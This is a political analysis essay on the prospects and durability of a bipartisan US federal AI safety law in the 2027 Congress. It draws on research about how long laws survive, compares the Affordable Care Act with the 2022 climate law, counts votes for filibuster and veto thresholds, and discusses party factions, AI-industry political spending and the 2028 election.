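Congress passes few laws with only one party's support, so there are few to compare with bipartisan laws. In *Non-Party Government* (2019), James Curry and Frances Lee examined the votes on every law enacted from 1973 to 2014. Most laws, including landmark ones, had substantial support from both parties, and this was nearly as true in the later years of that period as in the 1970s. When a majority party achieved one of its own priorities, most of the minority party in at least one chamber usually voted for it.

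This is good evidence that a party should expect to need the other party's help. It is weaker evidence that bipartisan laws are better or last longer, because the filibuster blocks most one-party bills and we can't see how they would have fared.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell looked at survival directly in *After Enactment* (2010), which followed every federal domestic program created between 1971 and 2003. Programs were more likely to end or shrink when the party balance in Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them. Citing their work in an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that a program has a 4 to 5% chance each year of dying or changing form during its first decade, when it is most vulnerable. If the risk is the same every year, the chance over ten years is:

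1 − 0.96^10 ≈ 34% at the lower rate

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% at the higher rate

Most programs therefore get through their first decade intact, even though control of Congress or the presidency often changes in that time. But these programs spent money, and the people who receive the money tend to defend it. An AI safety law would mostly impose duties on companies.

Compromise can make a law less stable in another way. Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan, in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008), found that Congress was more likely to amend major laws it had passed under divided government. This may be because negotiators who disagree leave the hardest questions for later. Amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so the finding doesn't mean compromises fail. It does suggest that much of a deal between a Democratic Congress and President Trump in 2027 would soon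 be reopened.

Support from both parties does not guarantee that a president will enforce a law. In 2024, large majorities of both parties in the House voted to ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and extended that order several times while his administration arranged a sale.

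### The climate law and the Affordable Care Act

Democrats passed both the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which expanded health insurance, and the climate law of 2022 without any Republican votes. Republicans promised to repeal both. They failed to repeal the health law in 2017 but largely repealed the climate law in 2025. Party-line passage can't explain why the two laws fared differently.

| | Affordable Care Act | Climate provisions of the 2022 law |
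|---|---|---|
| Time until Republicans controlled Congress and the presidency | Almost 7 years | Under 2½ years |
| Who would lose most from repeal | Millions of insured people, hospitals, state governments | Buyers of electric cars, energy developers, factory owners |
| Senate votes needed to undo it | A simple majority for taxes and spending, 60 for most insurance rules | A simple majority for nearly all of it |
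| What Republicans did | Came one vote short of passing a partial repeal | Ended or shortened many of the tax credits |

By 2017, people had been using insurance under the Affordable Care Act for three years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Republicans' last repeal bill would leave 16 million more people uninsured after a decade. Several Republican governors had accepted federal money to cover poor adults and didn't want to lose it. The bill failed in the Senate 51 to 49, with three Republicans opposed.

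The climate law had supporters in Republican districts too, but they had less to lose right away. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their colleagues to protect the law's energy tax credits, which were helping to pay for factories and power projects. That July, only two House Republicans voted against the final bill, which cut the credits. Factories that hadn't opened yet had no workers to complain, and Republicans needed the money for tax cuts.

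Besides its climate credits, the 2022 law let Medicare negotiate some drug prices and capped what older people pay for their prescriptions. Democrats passed both parts in the same vote, but in 2025 Republicans cut the climate credits and left nearly all of the drug provisions alone. This is the best evidence here that a law's benefits to people can protect it even when the other party had no part in writing it.

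The Affordable Care Act is weaker evidence that one-party laws last than it first appears. Scheffler (2024) calls its lost provisions "ghosts" and shows that Congress and the courts removed or reduced several of the most important ones, some before they took effect. To make the bill easier to pass, Democrats delayed the start of a tax on expensive health plans for years, and the tax never began. Scheffler argues that the same features that help a law pass can make it easier to dismantle later. The courts also came close to striking down the whole act more than once, and the Republican attempt to repeal it in 2017 fell one vote short.

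### How an AI law could fail without repeal

An AI safety law would have few defenders like those who saved health insurance. The RAISE Act doesn't pay benefits to anyone, and a voter whose state stopped collecting incident reports from AI companies would probably never know. The law would help people by preventing accidents, so they are unlikely to know that they benefited. Auditors would have a business to protect, and companies that had already paid to comply might not want new rivals to escape the rules, but neither group could bring crowds of angry constituents to town halls.

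The Senate's procedures would protect an AI safety law better than they protected the climate credits. Republicans cut those credits through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but excludes measures with little effect on the budget, so repealing a duty to test AI models would normally take 60 votes. If the filibuster survives, 41 senators could block repeal. The same 60-vote threshold would make the law hard to pass.

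Cutting the law's funding would be much easier than repealing it. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 with only three Republican votes in the Senate. Republicans never managed to abolish it, but in 2025 they used a simple majority to cut the limit on its funding by almost half. Trahan seems aware of this danger, and writes that oversight of AI "is only as strong as the people and tools behind it." Congress could fund inspectors through fees on large developers instead of an annual budget, though a president who opposed the law could still leave those jobs unfilled.

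These risks are more serious if the federal law preempts state ones. If Congress replaced the state laws on catastrophic risk and a later administration stopped enforcing the federal law, Americans could be left with no enforced law on the subject. Supporters who want to trade state laws for Republican votes could ask for a clause that returns the power to the states if federal audits stop.

### The votes in the new Congress

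Democrats won 54 Senate seats, which leaves 44 Republicans and two independents who vote with Democrats on who runs the chamber. Democrats also have 260 to 262 House seats, depending on two races that were still undecided on December 5. PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) reported that 258 seats already gave the party its largest House majority since 1992.

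If every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill, the numbers are:

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic side | Republicans needed | Share of Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260–262 | 0 | 0% |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 of 44 | 9% |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 of 44 | 25% |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260–262 | 28–30 of 173–175 | 16–17% |

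The 2022 gun law suggests how hard it would be to win enough Republican votes to override a veto. Over 30% of Republican senators and about one in 15 House Republicans voted for it. The same shares in 2027 would provide 13 Republican senators, enough to override a veto in the Senate, but only about 12 Republican representatives, fewer than half the number needed in the House.

AI safety starts with less support than that. Before the new Congress, five House Republicans were publicly working on the subject: the FRONTIER Act's three Republican sponsors, plus Celeste Maloy of Utah and Nathaniel Moran of Texas. More would surely vote for a popular bill than would write one, but it would be harder to find another 25 who would vote for one against the president's wishes.

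Democrats can pass a bill in the House even if more than 40 of their own members vote against it, but in the Senate they need a Republican vote to replace each Democratic vote they lose. If three Democratic senators opposed a bill as too weak and three opposed it as too strict, its sponsors would need ten Republicans instead of four to end a filibuster.

Trump could also let a bill become law without signing it, by doing nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, while Congress is in session. Congress could also put AI rules in the annual defense bill, which presidents find hard to reject. It overrode Trump's veto of one in January 2021. According to Trahan, the White House itself tried to use a defense bill to ban state AI laws.

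### What could pass in 2027

Hashim expects Congress to pass something much stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of the year. He predicts mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models, and narrower preemption. He reasons that Democrats have less need to compromise, and that Republicans who have just lost badly will feel freer to defy Trump and less afraid of the AI industry's super PACs. He even thinks strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless, might be possible.

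Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects the same Congress to pass a light-touch law. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he argues that the president's veto is the main constraint, since the administration still prefers to regulate AI as little as possible. The vote count favors Londono here, because the four Republican senators within reach would be of little use if Trump rejected the bill. The disagreement therefore comes down to whether he would sign it. Hashim thinks the defeat might lead Trump to dismiss the advisers who steered the party toward it, which is possible but is a guess about how Trump would react.

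Some Republicans want Trump to act on AI safety for the party's sake. Two days after the election, his former press secretary argued in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue by 2028 if they wrote Trump's own AI accord into law. Such a law would probably demand less of companies than Democrats want. But Trump's signature would show Republican voters that the law was theirs, which could protect it better than the support of a handful of dissenting senators.

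Writing in December, Trahan proposed going further than the bill she wrote with Jay Obernolte, whose safety and transparency requirements she now calls "table stakes." Her updated version would put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies, require reports of near misses, and let the government order specific fixes or pause a model when its developer had failed to control a catastrophic risk. She still describes the bill as an expression of bipartisan agreement, but a power to pause models goes well beyond disclosure and may test how much her Republican partners agree with her.

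Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is*, calls Moran arguably the most proactive House Republican on AI safety. Irwin also reports that Moran was hiring an AI fellow for the new Congress, apparently the only person a House member had directly recruited to work solely on AI. If Moran won't support a power to pause models, almost no other House Republican is likely to.

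Democrats also disagree among themselves, and Irwin and colleagues expect the party to split into several groups. One party insider told them, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." Progressives around Bernie Sanders favor moratoriums and protection for workers, while business-friendly Democrats prefer milder versions, such as agreements that make data centers benefit nearby towns. Another group wants to start with widely accepted measures, including the disclosure rules that California and New York already have. Others have taken up the AI safety lobby's demands for independent audits and limits on chip exports. Many new members have no position.

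AI money could deepen these splits. Janssen (2026) reports in *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* that rival tech super PACs had spent heavily that year and weren't going away. A Democrat who owes a primary win to Leading the Future may prefer disclosure, while one who had help from Public First may insist on audits. A bill could survive that disagreement in the House, where the majority is large, but not in the Senate.

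The companies have begun to sound more accommodating. Hashim expects them to tone down their opposition because they don't want to anger Congress and may face a Democratic president in 2029. The day after the election, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, published an essay in *Special Edition* calling for a new social contract for the AI era (Lehane, 2026). He compared the moment to 1932 and praised Franklin Roosevelt. The essay is evidence of a change in tone. Support for a particular bill, with its audits and penalties, would be much better evidence that the companies accept regulation, because they can praise regulation in general while their lobbyists try to weaken a bill's definitions.

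### How a two-party coalition could break

Few Republicans are willing to support AI safety law, and their number could shrink. Several of the party's candidates with ties to the safety side lost in November, and others are leaving Congress for ordinary reasons. Knox (2026), in *Chip Roy disagrees with Trump over how to manage future of AI*, reported that Roy, a Texas conservative, broke with Trump in September over the president's role in regulating AI and argued that Congress should take the lead. Roy had given up his House seat to run for state attorney general, so he won't be there to vote on a bill. Republicans who survived a Democratic wave also tend to come from the safest districts, where they are only at risk of losing in a primary.

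Democrats could also drive Republicans away by asking for too much in one bill. Most Democratic voters care more about jobs and electricity prices than about catastrophic risk, and the party's politicians know this. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona argues in *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (2026) that the finish line "must be creating economic opportunity for all Americans." That is a reasonable aim for AI policy, but the parties already disagree about wage and tax laws. A Republican who would vote for safety testing alone may vote against it if the same bill adds a tax on companies that replace workers.

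AI safety legislation can be kept separate from other AI proposals. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, proposed a tax program to protect workers from AI with Greg Casar in August, and then an AI safety outline with Maloy, the Utah Republican, in November. Because the proposals were separate, Maloy could support the safety outline without endorsing the tax program. If Democratic leaders decide that the safety bill is the only AI measure with a chance of passing, everyone with another AI proposal will be more tempted to attach it to that bill.

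Data centers are harder to keep separate from AI safety, since local opposition to them crosses party lines and gives safety advocates a reason to join in. A moratorium on new data centers might win over some Republican voters but lose the votes of Republican lawmakers who want to beat China in AI.

Anthropic's donations pose a different problem because they fit a story conservatives already tell. The company has given $40 million in two gifts to Public First Action, which says it has raised $80 million. If that total includes both gifts, half of it came from one AI developer. After the heads of the leading labs called for regulation and a slowdown in September, *Trump understands the real risk is if AI isn't powerful enough* (Lowe Doescher, 2026) described Democrats as marching "in lockstep" behind them. In this story, safety rules are a joint project of Democrats and large AI companies,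 so a Republican can oppose them as a populist.

In July 2026, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The project's ties to Anthropic limit its influence, because Republicans who distrust the company can dismiss the project along with the rest of the network. Conservative groups with their own donors, such as the Institute for Family Studies, may be more convincing.

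The 2028 presidential election may be the largest danger to bipartisan support for AI safety law. Lehane already calls AI the number-one issue of that election, and Stokel-Walker finds that the leading candidates are clearly divided on it. If Vice President Vance, who distrusts calls for regulation, won the Republican nomination and ran against a Democrat who promised strict rules, people would see every vote on AI in Congress as support for one nominee or the other. Voters who had never thought about incident reports would learn their party's position on them.

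The presidential primaries could show that both parties are divided over AI regulation, which would make it hard for either to claim the issue. Ron DeSantis, another possible Republican candidate, has defended states' right to regulate AI, and a serious contest between him and Vance would let Republican voters hear both positions from their own side. Democrats might disagree just as openly, since Gavin Newsom has both signed and vetoed AI safety bills as governor of California.

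Donors are preparing for that election. Campaign Legal Center calculated that AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms, far more than the AI super PACs had reported spending on federal races. Some of the rest went to state campaigns and nonprofit advertising, but Leading the Future alone had over $20 million left. Another group, Innovation Council Action, plans to score lawmakers on their loyalty to Trump's AI agenda. Its directors include executives from David Sacks's venture capital firm and, according to Irwin and colleagues, an apparent political consultant who "oversees" Vance's relationships with donors. With those ties, the group could later score lawmakers on their support for Vance's policy instead.

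Presidential candidates usually announce in the spring and summer of the year before the election. A bill that reached Trump's desk by then would let Republicans vote on AI safety before they had a nominee to defend. After that, even Republicans who liked the bill would have a reason to wait until November 2028.
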